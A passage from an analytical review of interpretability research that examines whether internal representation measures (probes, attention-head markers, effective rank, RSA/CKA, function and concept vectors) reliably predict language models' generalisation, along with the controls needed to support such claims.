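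No one-layer model had a hierarchical head, and none learned the nesting rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the unfamiliar strings, as the nesting rule requires. But the head was not necessary, because 32% of the models that rejected more than half of them did not have one.

A fairer test uses models that were not used to fit the predictor. Li and colleagues compared the hierarchical heads with two alternatives. One was a statistical model that used five generic measures of attention, such as the largest weight and the share of attention on the last tenth of the string. The other used no internal measurements, only the network's depth, number of heads and weight decay. The scores are AUROCs, so chance is 0.5.

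| Predictor | New models, familiar training settings | New models, unfamiliar training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When other models with the same settings were available for comparison, the settings alone gave a better forecast than measurements from inside the network. For models with new settings, the settings were almost useless as a predictor, while attention still carried some information. A developer would most want a marker in this second situation, but 0.73 is a modest score and an average over only six groups of settings.

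The five statistics are unrelated to nesting, yet they did slightly better than the heads that Li and colleagues chose for their meaning. This supports the claim that you can forecast a model's behaviour without understanding it. It also means that a successful forecast is weak evidence for the interpretation behind it.

### Heads that predict a rule and work against it

Li and colleagues then disabled the attention patterns by making every head spread its attention equally over all earlier positions. If hierarchical heads carried out the nesting rule, models that had them should have become worse at applying it.

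Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violating positions. Sign-matching heads do so only when the last position in the string is a violation, and otherwise attend to non-violating positions. The last position is never a violation in the unfamiliar strings, because they all have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. Disabling attention made models with violation-detecting heads follow the nesting rule less, as expected, but made models with sign-matching heads follow it more. Disabling one head at a time had weaker effects in the same directions.

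Sign-matching heads thus suppressed the rule even though they predicted its presence. Li and colleagues suggest that the heads might be a side effect of learning to check nesting, or might malfunction on unfamiliar strings. Either way, a measurement can predict well even when the thing it measures has the opposite causal effect from the one expected.

This result is less striking because Li and colleagues classify heads by their behaviour on the unfamiliar strings, which a forecaster would not have. When they classify heads by their behaviour on familiar strings instead, disabling either type tends to reduce nesting. One reason may be that a quarter of the heads that are sign-matching on familiar strings consistently attend to violations on unfamiliar ones. The heads that a forecaster could use may therefore support the rule on average.

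In the ablations, disabling attention also reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and a model's drop on familiar strings correlated only weakly (0.24) with its drop on unfamiliar ones. A researcher who ran a causal test only on familiar strings might therefore conclude that a head did nothing, even though the model relied on it heavily for unfamiliar strings.

### The same approach on English questions

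Li and colleagues repeated the study with 79 language models that turn statements into questions. Each has about 19 million weights, and they differ essentially only in their random seeds. Given "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", a model should produce a question that begins "Does my unicorn move". It can do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. In the training sentences, these are always the same word. In "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", they differ, and only moving the main clause's auxiliary gives a grammatical question.

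The marker this time was an attention head in the first three layers that puts more than a fifth of its attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Of the 79 models, 59 had such a head. Li and colleagues report that 76% of those 59 followed the main-clause rule (precision 0.76) and that 85% of the models following the rule had the head (recall 0.85). The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.80.

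These figures imply that 45 of the 59 models with the head followed the main-clause rule, and that 53 of all 79 did. Guessing that every model follows the rule would give a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 1, so the F1 score would again be 0.80. The F1 score therefore overstates how useful the head is as a predictor. The head does carry some information, since models that had it were significantly more likely to use the main auxiliary, and its AUROC in cross-validation was 0.76.

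The familiar data also don't justify calling the head hierarchical. In every familiar sentence the main auxiliary is also the first auxiliary, so a head that attends to it fits either rule. Disabling these heads changed the models' use of the main-clause rule by less than one percentage point on average, so they seem to play no causal role that this test could detect. Their usefulness as markers is limited and unexplained.

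### Will a marker work on other models?

The obvious objection is that a correlation found in one population of models may disappear in another. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, describe a case where this happened. The marker was the effective rank of the matrix that turns a language model's last vector into scores for the next token. To compute it, one divides the matrix's singular values by their sum to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and then takes

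exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ).

If ten directions have equal shares and the rest have none, the effective rank is 10. Earlier researchers studied Pythia, a family of open language models whose smallest members get worse late in training. The effective rank drops at the same time, and several of these researchers concluded that a low rank causes the decline in performance.

Kulkarni and colleagues trained a 14-million-weight model with the same configuration as the smallest Pythia, except for one change in how the attention layers are arranged. Its performance did not decline, and it did not lose rank. A second version, trained on less text and in smaller batches, ended up with a low rank, but its performance did not decline either. Low rank therefore accompanied the decline in Pythia but was not enough to cause it, and a developer who used low rank as a warning sign would have raised a false alarm about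 the second version.

Kulkarni and colleagues then trained 108 models with 4 million to 75 million weights (excluding embeddings), varying the amount of text and the training settings. The best models tended to have a high effective rank, but so did many poor ones, and models with nearly the same loss could differ in effective rank by a factor of two or more. Loss on unfamiliar text, such as computer code, rose almost linearly with loss on familiar text, and effective rank added no consistent information. After fine-tuning on Python code, neither effective rank nor the original loss reliably predicted performance. They also tried other measures, including some computed from the last layer's activations, and none was reliable.

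This result seems to contradict Chou and colleagues because the two studies addressed different questions. Kulkarni and colleagues included models of very different quality, so ordinary loss was bound to be a strong predictor. Their shift also resembles the corrupted images more than the new classes, because the model still predicts tokens from the same vocabulary. In both studies, performance on familiar data was the better predictor when the outputs kept their meaning.

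A marker should therefore improve on predictions made from in-distribution performance alone. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) has a method that could be adapted to test this. It studies whether language models that do well on one out-of-distribution test also do well on another. Using many checkpoints from a model's fine-tuning, it fits each out-of-distribution score from the in-distribution score. It then takes the residuals, the part of each score that in-distribution performance doesn't explain, and correlates them between tests. Replacing one of the two tests with a marker would show how much the marker adds. If the residuals from two tests are unrelated, no single marker can forecast both.

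Training settings need the same treatment. Kulkarni and colleagues found that larger batches and weaker weight decay changed effective rank, raising and lowering it respectively, without consistently affecting performance. They conclude that such measures mostly reflect the training setup. Results from the bracket models support this, since depth, number of heads and weight decay predicted the rule better than attention did when the settings were familiar. Chou and colleagues also varied the learning rate and weight decay, so it would be useful to know how well those two settings alone predict transfer in their networks.

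A defender of markers can fairly reply that doctors also have to recheck a test before using it on a new group of patients. But rechecking a marker requires many comparable models whose failures are already known, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method depended on having hundreds of models and a clear definition of each rule. Training hundreds of small transformers is feasible, but hardly anyone could do the same with large language models.

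Training for a good score carries a further risk. Chou and colleagues suggest that their findings could lead to training methods that control the geometry directly, but a marker can predict success without causing it. Raising the dimension is clearly not enough by itself, since untrained networks have a very high dimension.

### The evidence for large language models

None of these studies shows that a marker chosen in advance can tell which of several large language models will fail on a new kind of input. Chou and colleagues tested image networks and list language as an open problem. Li and colleagues' largest models have about 19 million weights and learned artificial tasks. Kulkarni and colleagues studied ordinary language modelling, but used small models and got mostly negative results. Sun's work used models with billions of weights, but did not test circuit stability as a predictor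 on held-out models. *Representational Homomorphism Error Predicts Compositional Generalization In Language Models* (An and Du, 2026) proposes another internal measure, meant to predict how well language models handle new combinations of familiar parts. It would have to pass the same checks against performance on familiar inputs and training settings.

Lee and colleagues are similarly cautious about current methods. They assess whether the claims of four families of interpretability methods are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and find that no family clearly meets all three standards. Probing comes closest, with reproducible results and a "maybe" on the other two. Attention patterns fail on all three, which is harsh given how much information Li and colleagues got from them. Lee and colleagues add that a geometric argument yields no prediction until someone commits to a particular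 quantity, and that this quantity must also distinguish between explanations, since two different changes in a representation may both fit the same failure.

One result on language models suggests that internal measurements may predict failure less well when they ignore causes. Li and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues (2025), who simulated out-of-distribution conditions and tried to predict a model's errors from its internal features. Features that had a causal effect on the model's answers to familiar inputs predicted the errors better than features that did not.

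## Third view: representation scores say little without tests of behaviour and cause

Huang and colleagues' result is what we would expect on the third view. On this view, a score for stability or abstraction is a reason to do further experiments, but is weak evidence by itself about how a model works or will behave. A probe can read features that the model may not use. Two networks can produce identical outputs from very different representations. Most scores also give the greatest weight to the features that vary most, which may not be the most important ones.

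### A readable feature may be unused

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may succeed by memorising labels without reading anything the model computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect this. Suppose a probe identifies parts of speech. For the control task, the researcher assigns every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which the word keeps wherever it appears, and trains the same kind of probe on these labels. The model had no reason to encode them, so the probe has to memorise which label goes with which word. Its selectivity is

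selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A probe that scored 95% on the real task and 90% on the control task would have a selectivity of only 5 points, so the high score would be poor evidence that the model represents grammar.

Each word has to keep the same random label wherever it occurs. If every occurrence got its own random label, no probe could predict held-out labels better than chance, and selectivity would add nothing to ordinary accuracy. Using word-level labels, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than multilayer ones at similar accuracy on parts of speech, which is a reason to prefer linear probes.

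Control tasks have their own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but it gets a single control label, so the best model for the task memorises each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity was misleading. A probe that works by prompting the model scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Activations usually identify the current word, which is all that memorising the labels requires, so success on the control task doesn't come from the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) suggests measuring instead how compactly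 the labels can be encoded with the help of the representations, which penalises complicated probes.

Researchers still use control tasks with large models, but they can choose the random labels to match the most likely shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. It uses patching, which replaces an activation in one run of a model with one from another run. Probes are trained to predict, from a hidden state in a model's written reasoning, whether patching that state will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. One control therefore gives every state at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. At the layers in the main analysis, all 50 probes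 beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 in AUROC for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen, which shows that they had detected something about success that position could not explain.

### Removing the feature

Passing a control task shows that a representation encodes a variable, but not that the model uses it. Elazar and colleagues, in *Amnesic Probing* (2020), tested for use by removing the variable and measuring the change in behaviour. If a probe reads a variable along a direction w of length 1, replacing each activation vector h with

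h′ = h − (w · h)w

deletes everything along that direction. The researcher trains a new probe on what remains and repeats the deletion until no linear probe succeeds. The rest of the model then runs on the altered activations. Elazar and colleagues found that high probe accuracy for a property did not mean that the model used the property to predict words.

Any deletion may damage a model, so a fall in accuracy alone doesn't show that the model used the deleted information. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets out four conditions for concluding that a model uses, for example, syntactic information. The model must contain the information, and removing it must make the model worse at predicting words. The loss must be greater than the loss from removing the same amount of random information, and putting the information back should bring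 performance close to its original level. The paper also replaces the repeated deletions with two more precise methods. One removes only the directions between the average activations of the classes. The other, LEACE, makes the smallest change that prevents every linear classifier from recovering the information.

Unlearning is training meant to make a model forget certain content. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trains a small decoder on each layer of models that have been through unlearning and tests it on held-out questions. It points out that a model can fail every multiple-choice question about the content even when a decoder can still recover the correct answers from its hidden states.

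A probe may score well because it has learned the answers itself. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) guards against this using an artificial language. The fine-tuning data leave out some of the language's grammatical rules. The probe is trained only on sequences that follow the remaining rules, then tested on sequences that contain a deleted one. It can succeed only if the model still represents the deleted rule, and does so in the same way as the others.

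A defender of probing can point out that removal tests also miss things. The formula above blocks linear readouts, but later layers may recover the variable nonlinearly or from another token. A removal test run only on familiar inputs can miss a feature that matters on unfamiliar ones, as with Li and colleagues' parenthesis models.

### The same outputs from different representations

Braun and colleagues show mathematically why the same behaviour doesn't require the same representation. In a two-layer linear network, the first layer turns an input x into hidden activations h = W₁x, and the second turns these into the output y = W₂h. Take any invertible matrix Q. Multiplying by Q and then by its inverse changes nothing, so

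y = W₂W₁x = (W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x.

A network with weights QW₁ and W₂Q⁻¹ therefore gives the same output as the original for every input, but its hidden activations are Qh instead of h. LoRA's correction BA can be factored differently in the same way, because (BQ⁻¹)(QA) equals BA but produces different intermediate values.

CKA, Procrustes and RSA with Euclidean distance don't change if Q is a rotation. Other choices of Q, such as the fivefold stretch in the earlier four-point example, can change all three a great deal. But if the next layer divides the stretched activation by five, the network's output stays the same.

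The hidden layer can also carry information that is irrelevant to the task, as long as the second layer cancels it. This freedom made the elephant possible. Braun and colleagues moved networks at random among such solutions. A linear decoder trained on the starting representation soon became inaccurate, although the networks' outputs on the task stayed the same. RSA scores between these networks fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the networks computed the same function.

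Noise removes some of this freedom, but it depends on where the noise is. Consider a network with one weight per layer, so that y = w₂w₁x. Noise e in the input changes the output by w₂w₁e, which depends only on the product of the weights. The versions (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are equally robust. Noise in the weights themselves changes the output, for an input of 1, by about

w₂e₁ + w₁e₂,

which has a variance of σ²(w₁² + w₂²) if both noises are independent with variance σ². This is 2σ² for the first version and about 100σ² for the second.

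In the full network, the expected error under weight noise grows with ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², where the columns of X are the training inputs. Networks that minimise this sum all have the same table of similarities between inputs, which the training data determine. Braun and colleagues call such representations task-specific. Unlike robustness to input noise, robustness to weight noise therefore leads to a representation that reflects the task.

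Accuracy on new data doesn't determine the representation either. Braun and colleagues found that networks can fit the training data perfectly, make the smallest possible error on a second dataset, and still have almost arbitrary hidden representations. So the first view is wrong for this kind of network if it claims that good generalisation requires a particular representation.

They also tested nonlinear networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. They reshaped the activations for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted label of any training image. When they made only changes that preserve the output exactly, such as duplicating a neuron and halving its outgoing weights, accuracy on new images stayed the same until they added noise.

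The main reply is that training doesn't arrive at these solutions at random. The digit networks began with small weights and developed task-specific representations before anyone reshaped those representations. Braun and colleagues note that gradient descent may tend towards solutions with small weights, and they deliberately leave how a network reaches its solution out of their analysis. The mathematics shows that function can't be inferred from representation in general. The two may still be closely related among models trained in the same way, but researchers have to establish that by experiment.

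### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that were produced in different ways but draw pictures that look identical. Each network takes a pixel's horizontal and vertical position and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where users chose their favourites from 15 images at a time and a program bred new networks from the ones that had drawn them. Over many generations, users arrived at a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues trained the second network by gradient descent to copy the skull, using an equivalent architecture and starting from random weights.

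Plotting a neuron's activation at every pixel gives an image of what that neuron responds to. Left-right symmetry appears in the early layers of the Picbreeder network and persists, but it appears only at the output of the trained network. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network can open or close the skull's mouth and leave the rest intact, while in the trained network it distorts the picture incoherently. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured and entangled, because it handles one idea, such as symmetry, in several disconnected pieces, and unrelated features interfere with each other.

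Kumar and colleagues checked whether the trained network would look just as orderly along different axes, as a rotated version of a tidy representation would. They plotted principal components and moved the weights along random directions, and the contrast remained.

The comparison fits Braun and colleagues' result on noise in the weights. Both skull networks are right at every pixel, so neither generalises better on any input. They respond differently when their weights change, which could matter for fine-tuning. Kumar and colleagues argue that a fractured network will also generalise poorly where training data are sparse, but the skull comparison does not provide a test of this.

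Kumar and colleagues' evidence about language models is also indirect. In three attempts at each problem, GPT-3 always added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly and always failed with chickens, ducks and geese. This suggests that it didn't use the same addition procedure for both, but the answers alone don't reveal the mechanism. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that it may have learned a single procedure or merely covered more cases. They present their account as a hypothesis, and it has not been established for large models.

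### When one feature accounts for most of the variance

Scores can also mislead when a network has learned exactly what it should. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two independent features of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks reported both features perfectly on held-out lists, and the last layer reads both in the same way.

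To measure how strongly the representation encodes a feature f, they predicted the activations φ(x) from the feature's value with a linear regression. After subtracting the average activations, the share of variance that the feature explains is

R² = 1 − Σ‖φ(x) − Wf(x)‖² / Σ‖φ(x)‖²,

where W holds the fitted coefficients and the sums run over the test inputs. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, put the result at over 50% for the easy feature and around 5% for the hard one.

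Features with more variance have more influence on the usual scores. With these figures, the easy feature contributes about ten times as much as the hard one to the average squared distance between inputs, and it gets roughly a hundred times the weight in CKA. The first two principal components showed two clusters for the easy feature and no sign of the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only those two components, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one was at chance. They had to keep at least four components before it rose above chance.

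RSA was misleading in the same way. Its similarity score could be lower for two networks that both computed hard features than for either of them paired with a network that computed only easy features. Cosine distance and Euclidean distance gave similar results.

The gap arises partly because networks learn the easy feature first, and its variance keeps growing while they learn the hard one. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Networks can also compute the hard feature through several intermediate steps, which spreads its variance over more directions. The gap disappeared when Lampinen and colleagues trained on the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of the four relevant entries.

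Frequency and output order matter as well as difficulty. Features present in 10% of the training data explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, and transformers represented features more strongly if they had to report them earlier in the output. The bias towards easy features also had exceptions: one type of image network favoured shape over colour, although colour was easier to learn, and a combination of common training settings slightly favoured hard features.

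The hard feature was no less important to the output despite its low variance. For each feature, Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the average activations with and without it, then added multiples of that difference to the activations or subtracted them. This could reverse the network's answer about either feature without affecting its answer about the other, and reversing the answer about the hard feature required a smaller change to the activations.

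This experiment also supports a moderate defence of representation analysis, since the readable features did drive the answers. Variance also mattered for later learning. New classifiers were trained on the networks' representations to predict a label that both features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied more on the easy one. A strong feature may therefore shape how an adapted model generalises, but its share of the variance does not measure its importance to what the network already computes.

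### How much of a shift comes from a longer prompt?

Prompting adds another problem, because worked examples lengthen the input, and that alone may change activations. In *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, Ovcharov (2026) tested the idea that examples harm a model by distorting its representations, so that a larger shift means more harm. In the study, 12 open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters classified Ukrainian news texts by topic and court cases by outcome, with and without examples.

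The few-shot prompts were five to eight times as long as the prompts without examples. For the control, Ovcharov replaced the examples with random text of the same length. If h₀ is the activation vector at the classification position without examples, h₁ the vector with them, and h₂ the vector with random text, then

total shift = 1 − cos(h₀, h₁),
length shift = 1 − cos(h₀, h₂),

and the difference between the two shifts is the part attributed to the examples' content. The table shows four of the models on the news task.

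| Model | Total shift | Length shift | Content shift | Length's share | Change in accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 8B | 0.610 | 0.087 | 0.523 | 14% | +23.5 points |
| Mistral 7B | 0.451 | 0.205 | 0.246 | 45% | +47.5 points |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.157 | 0.017 | 0.139 | 11% | +14.7 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.319 | 0.252 | 0.067 | 79% | −2.5 points |

According to the abstract, length accounts for 40–79% of the shift, but the published values for all 12 models range from 11% to 79%, with a median of about 22%, and only three models are above 40%. Length was thus a serious confounder for a few models, including the one that did worse with examples, while content accounted for most of the shift in the others.

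Among the ten models that gave usable answers, those with a larger content shift tended to benefit more from the examples (rank correlation 0.65, p = 0.043). Ovcharov describes this as a reversal of the distortion hypothesis and contrasts it with a correlation of 0.20 for the total shift. But the correlation for the total shift was already positive, and the published values give a rank correlation of about 0.42, so the control strengthened a positive relationship. The robustness check is also unreliable. Ovcharov reports that leaving out Granite lowers the correlation to 0.50, but the published values give 0.87.

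Ovcharov then stopped the final token in Llama 3.3 70B from attending to the examples. Accuracy rose from 55.9% to 59.3%, slightly above the 58.3% without examples. With 204 news texts, the rise is seven texts and the gap above the no-example score is two, and the original fall in accuracy was not statistically significant. If the examples did lower accuracy, they did so with very little content shift, which is another reason not to treat the size of a shift as a measure of its effect.

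Subtracting the two shifts can also mislead because cosine distances don't add up like lengths along a line. Suppose h₀ is (1, 0, 0), random text moves it to (0, 1, 0) and real examples move it to (0, 0, 1). Both shifts are 1, so the content shift is zero, even though the examples and the random text move h₀ to different places. Comparing h₁ directly with h₂ would show the difference. Ovcharov also notes that random text differs from real examples in more than meaning, and suggests adding controls with shuffled examples and wrong labels.

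### Controls for causal tests and for representation studies

Researchers usually supplement correlational evidence with interventions, but these can mislead too. Researchers often use principal components, clustering or regression to choose what to intervene on, so they may never test a low-variance feature. *Representation biases* also warns that a strong intervention on one feature can overwhelm the contribution of others and make that feature look like the only cause. In the extreme case, a system could compute on homomorphically encrypted data, and no simple probe would find the features it was using. Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend characterising behaviour as completely as possible, across varied conditions, and checking whether the known features account for all of it.

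Lee and colleagues add that the same intervention often has different effects on similar inputs, or changes several behaviours at once. They cite a feature linked to a chat model's refusals. Researchers had found it in chat-formatted text, but it failed to generalise to ordinary web text.

Suppose a researcher finds that film-review examples in a prompt make sentiment easier to read from a model's activations, and wants to claim that this is why the model's answers improve. To support that claim, the researcher would need most of the following controls.

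| Control | Alternative explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Random text of the same length as the examples | The prompt is longer |
| The same examples with shuffled labels | The subject or format of the examples matters, not the labels |
| A probe trained on control labels | The probe memorises |
| Separate measurements for sentiment, length and topic | One high-variance feature dominates the score |
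| Removing the sentiment directions, compared with removing as many random ones | The model doesn't use the feature, or any deletion would do the same damage |
| Repeating the removal on unfamiliar reviews | The feature matters only for familiar inputs |

Fine-tuning needs a different control from random text, because any further training can change the activations. The researcher can fine-tune a second copy of the model on the same reviews for the same number of steps, but with shuffled labels. Changes that appear in both copies are not evidence that the model learned the task.

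## Do the format-independent features drive the model's answers?

If models generalise because their features are abstract, as Zeng and Wang argue, then the features that encode a task the same way in every prompt format should have a large effect on the model's answers. Researchers who distrust representation scores think these features may have very little effect. One way to test this is to rank a model's attention heads by their effect on the answer, rank them again by how consistently they encode the task across formats, and compare the two rankings.

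### How to make a function vector

The causal ranking comes from Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. They wanted to find where a model holds a task that it has picked up from examples in its prompt, such as giving the opposite of a word. Their method has five steps:

1. Collect few-shot prompts that the model answers correctly, and average each attention head's output at the last token. Call this average ā.
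2. Make corrupted prompts by shuffling the answers among the examples, so that "hot" might go with "small" and the examples no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Run the model on a corrupted prompt, but replace the output of one head with ā. This is activation patching.
4. Score the head by how much the replacement raises the probability of the correct answer y, averaged over prompts and tasks:

   effect = P(y | corrupted prompt, head's output set to ā) − P(y | corrupted prompt).

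5. Take the heads with the highest scores and add up their average outputs for the task.

The sum is the task's function vector. For GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, Todd and colleagues used 10 of its 448 heads. They then gave the model a word with no examples and added the function vector to the activations at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. On six simple tasks, accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, counting only words that the model got right when given ten examples. Adding the average of the layer's whole activation vector instead gave an accuracy of only 9.5%.

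Hendel, Geva and Globerson developed a similar idea at about the same time in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023). Their task vector is the hidden state at the last arrow of a prompt with examples in the form "hot → cold". *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that the two methods extract similar representations.

Todd and colleagues described function vectors as robust to changes of context. In 20 other templates, again without examples, the vectors raised GPT-J's average accuracy from 6.2% to 40.0%. They also worked in ordinary sentences, such as one beginning 'The word "x", means'. But the 20 templates differed only in the labels and separators around the words. None changed the kind of question, for instance by offering a choice of answers.

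### Two rankings of the same heads

Opiełka and colleagues made that larger change. They used seven relations between words (antonym, synonym, category, cause and effect, translation, past tense, and plural), each in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English, which the model answers with a letter in brackets. They ran 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, 1,050 in total, through two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models.

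Opiełka and colleagues first ranked the heads by patching effect, averaged over all the formats. They then ranked them using representational similarity analysis (RSA), comparing the similarities among each head's outputs with a table that marks two prompts as similar whenever they share a relation, whatever their format. A head scores well if, for example, its outputs for antonym prompts in different formats resemble each other more than they resemble its outputs for other relations. The researchers call the sum of the top heads' outputs in this second ranking a concept vector.

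| Model | Heads in the model | Heads in both top 20s | Heads in both top 100s | Expected by chance in both top 100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 784 | 4 | 39 | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5,120 | 1 | 13 | 2 |

None of the five most consistent heads in any model was among the five with the largest effect on the answer. The top 100s overlap three to seven times as much as expected by chance, so the two rankings are somewhat related. But only a few heads in each model had a measurable effect on the answer, and almost none of those were among the most consistent.

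Function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. In Llama 70B, function vectors clustered by format, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90 within a cluster, while concept vectors clustered by relation. The function vectors still clustered by format when the model answered multiple-choice questions with a word instead of a letter.

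Function vectors could share a code for "antonym" across formats even if their cosine similarity is low. Opiełka and colleagues argue that cosine similarity would reveal such a code, and conclude that the vectors instead encode something like "antonym in multiple-choice format". But suppose every function vector is the sum of a format part and a relation part, all of these parts are perpendicular to one another, and the format part accounts for 90% of the squared length. Two different relations in the same format then have a cosine of 0.9, while the same relation in two formats has a cosine of only 0.1, even though its relation part is identical in both. A strong format signal could therefore make the vectors nearly perpendicular across formats even if the relation code were perfectly abstract. A better test would be to subtract each format's average vector and then check whether a classifier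 for the relation transfers between formats, as in CCGP.

Another of their experiments suggests that there may be a shared part. They patched heads' average outputs on multiple-choice prompts into corrupted open-ended English prompts. The most effective head raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.23, so at least some of what it carried about the relation was probably usable in the other format. Patching from open-ended to multiple-choice prompts had almost no effect (0.02 at most). In all six combinations of formats, the five most effective heads included some of the original function-vector heads and none of the concept-vector heads.

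### Steering towards "sweet"

Opiełka and colleagues tested whether concept vectors can influence answers at all, using prompts with conflicting examples. Each prompt contains three examples of one relation, such as antonyms, and two of English-to-French translation, followed by a new word. Without intervention, the models tend to translate the new word. To push the model towards the other relation, the researchers added a multiple of a function vector or a concept vector to the activations at the last token. They took these vectors from separate prompts, either in the same format as the test (open-ended English) or in a different one.

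When the new word was "salty", Llama 70B initially gave 49% probability to the start of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which tokens gained the most probability.

| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" (+56 points) | "sweet" (+49) |
| Open-ended French | "su" (+31), "dou" (+27) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

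"Su" and "dou" are the beginnings of *sucré* and *doux*, French words for sweet, and an opening bracket starts every multiple-choice answer. The function vector therefore also pushed the model towards the format of the prompts it came from. Across all seven relations, function vectors usually had the larger effect when the formats matched, and concept vectors were more consistent when the formats differed. When the test was in Spanish, concept vectors from English prompts steered the model towards Spanish antonyms, so they strengthened the relation while the prompt determined the language.

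The comparison may exaggerate how much format information the function vectors carry. For Llama 70B, Opiełka and colleagues multiplied both kinds of vector by 10, which also multiplied the format part of each vector. They chose this setting because it worked best on average across formats. In an earlier study they had used unscaled function vectors, though with 100 heads instead of five.

Concept vectors did almost nothing in prompts with no examples, so they can strengthen a relation already in the prompt but can't introduce one. The earlier study found the same contrast, with function vectors reaching 58% accuracy in Llama 70B and concept vectors 2%.

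### What the earlier study of analogies found

That study, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), used the two Llama models and three of the relations. It was the first of the two papers to report that function vectors change with the question format and that a few other heads encode the relation more consistently. It also reports two results that bear on whether abstract features affect the model's answers.

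First, the concept vector sometimes represented the correct relation when the model's answer was wrong. Opiełka and colleagues take this to mean that the model detects the relation and then may or may not use it. But a model can detect that the task is to give antonyms and still be unable to produce the antonym of a particular word, so these errors don't show that the model failed to use the relation. The opposite mismatch also occurs. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) found that function vectors can work even where the task can't be read by passing intermediate activations through the model's output matrix, although Nadaf had expected them to fail there.

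Second, they looked for a shared code for "next" and "previous" across tasks such as naming the following weekday or picking the item beside a marker. No attention head scored above 0.16, whereas the best head for the verbal relations scored 0.75. Llama 70B still answered 98% of the questions about familiar lists correctly, and 62% of those with a marker. Evidently, a model can do well on a familiar task without an abstract code that this method can detect.

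The model did poorly on less familiar material, as we would expect on the first view. In puzzles such as "if abc becomes abd, what does ghi become?", its accuracy fell from 35% with the normal alphabet to 10% with a slightly rearranged one and 0% with a heavily rearranged one. However, each alphabet had only 20 prompts, so the first fall is from seven correct answers to two, and accuracy was already low with the normal alphabet. The paper also acknowledges that the model may encode "next" nonlinearly.

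### Instructions and worked examples

A user can also specify a task by describing it. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, compared function vectors from worked examples with function vectors from instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city", over 50 simple tasks. An instruction has no labels to shuffle, so they corrupted the prompt by replacing the instruction with random tokens, a piece of Wikipedia text or an instruction for a different task. The replacements matched the original's probability and, at least roughly, its length. They otherwise followed Todd and colleagues' method, using the top 20 heads in each case.

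The instruction vectors raised accuracy on prompts with no instructions from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. The two top-20 lists shared seven heads in each of the two 3-billion-weight Llama models and four in each of the two 8-billion-weight models. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the two ways of prompting use partly overlapping mechanisms rather than producing a common task representation. The overlap deserves as much emphasis as the difference, since two random lists would share less than one head on average.

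Counting only the top 20 heads may also understate how much examples and instructions share. In these four models, the top 20 heads for examples had average effects two to five times as large as the top 20 for instructions. The effect of instructions seems to be spread over more heads, so a list of 20 leaves out more of it.

Adding both vectors gave higher accuracy than adding either alone in three of the four models, which suggests that the two carry different information. As a control, Davidson and colleagues added the same vector twice. In some models this worked about as well as adding both, so part of the gain came from a stronger intervention.

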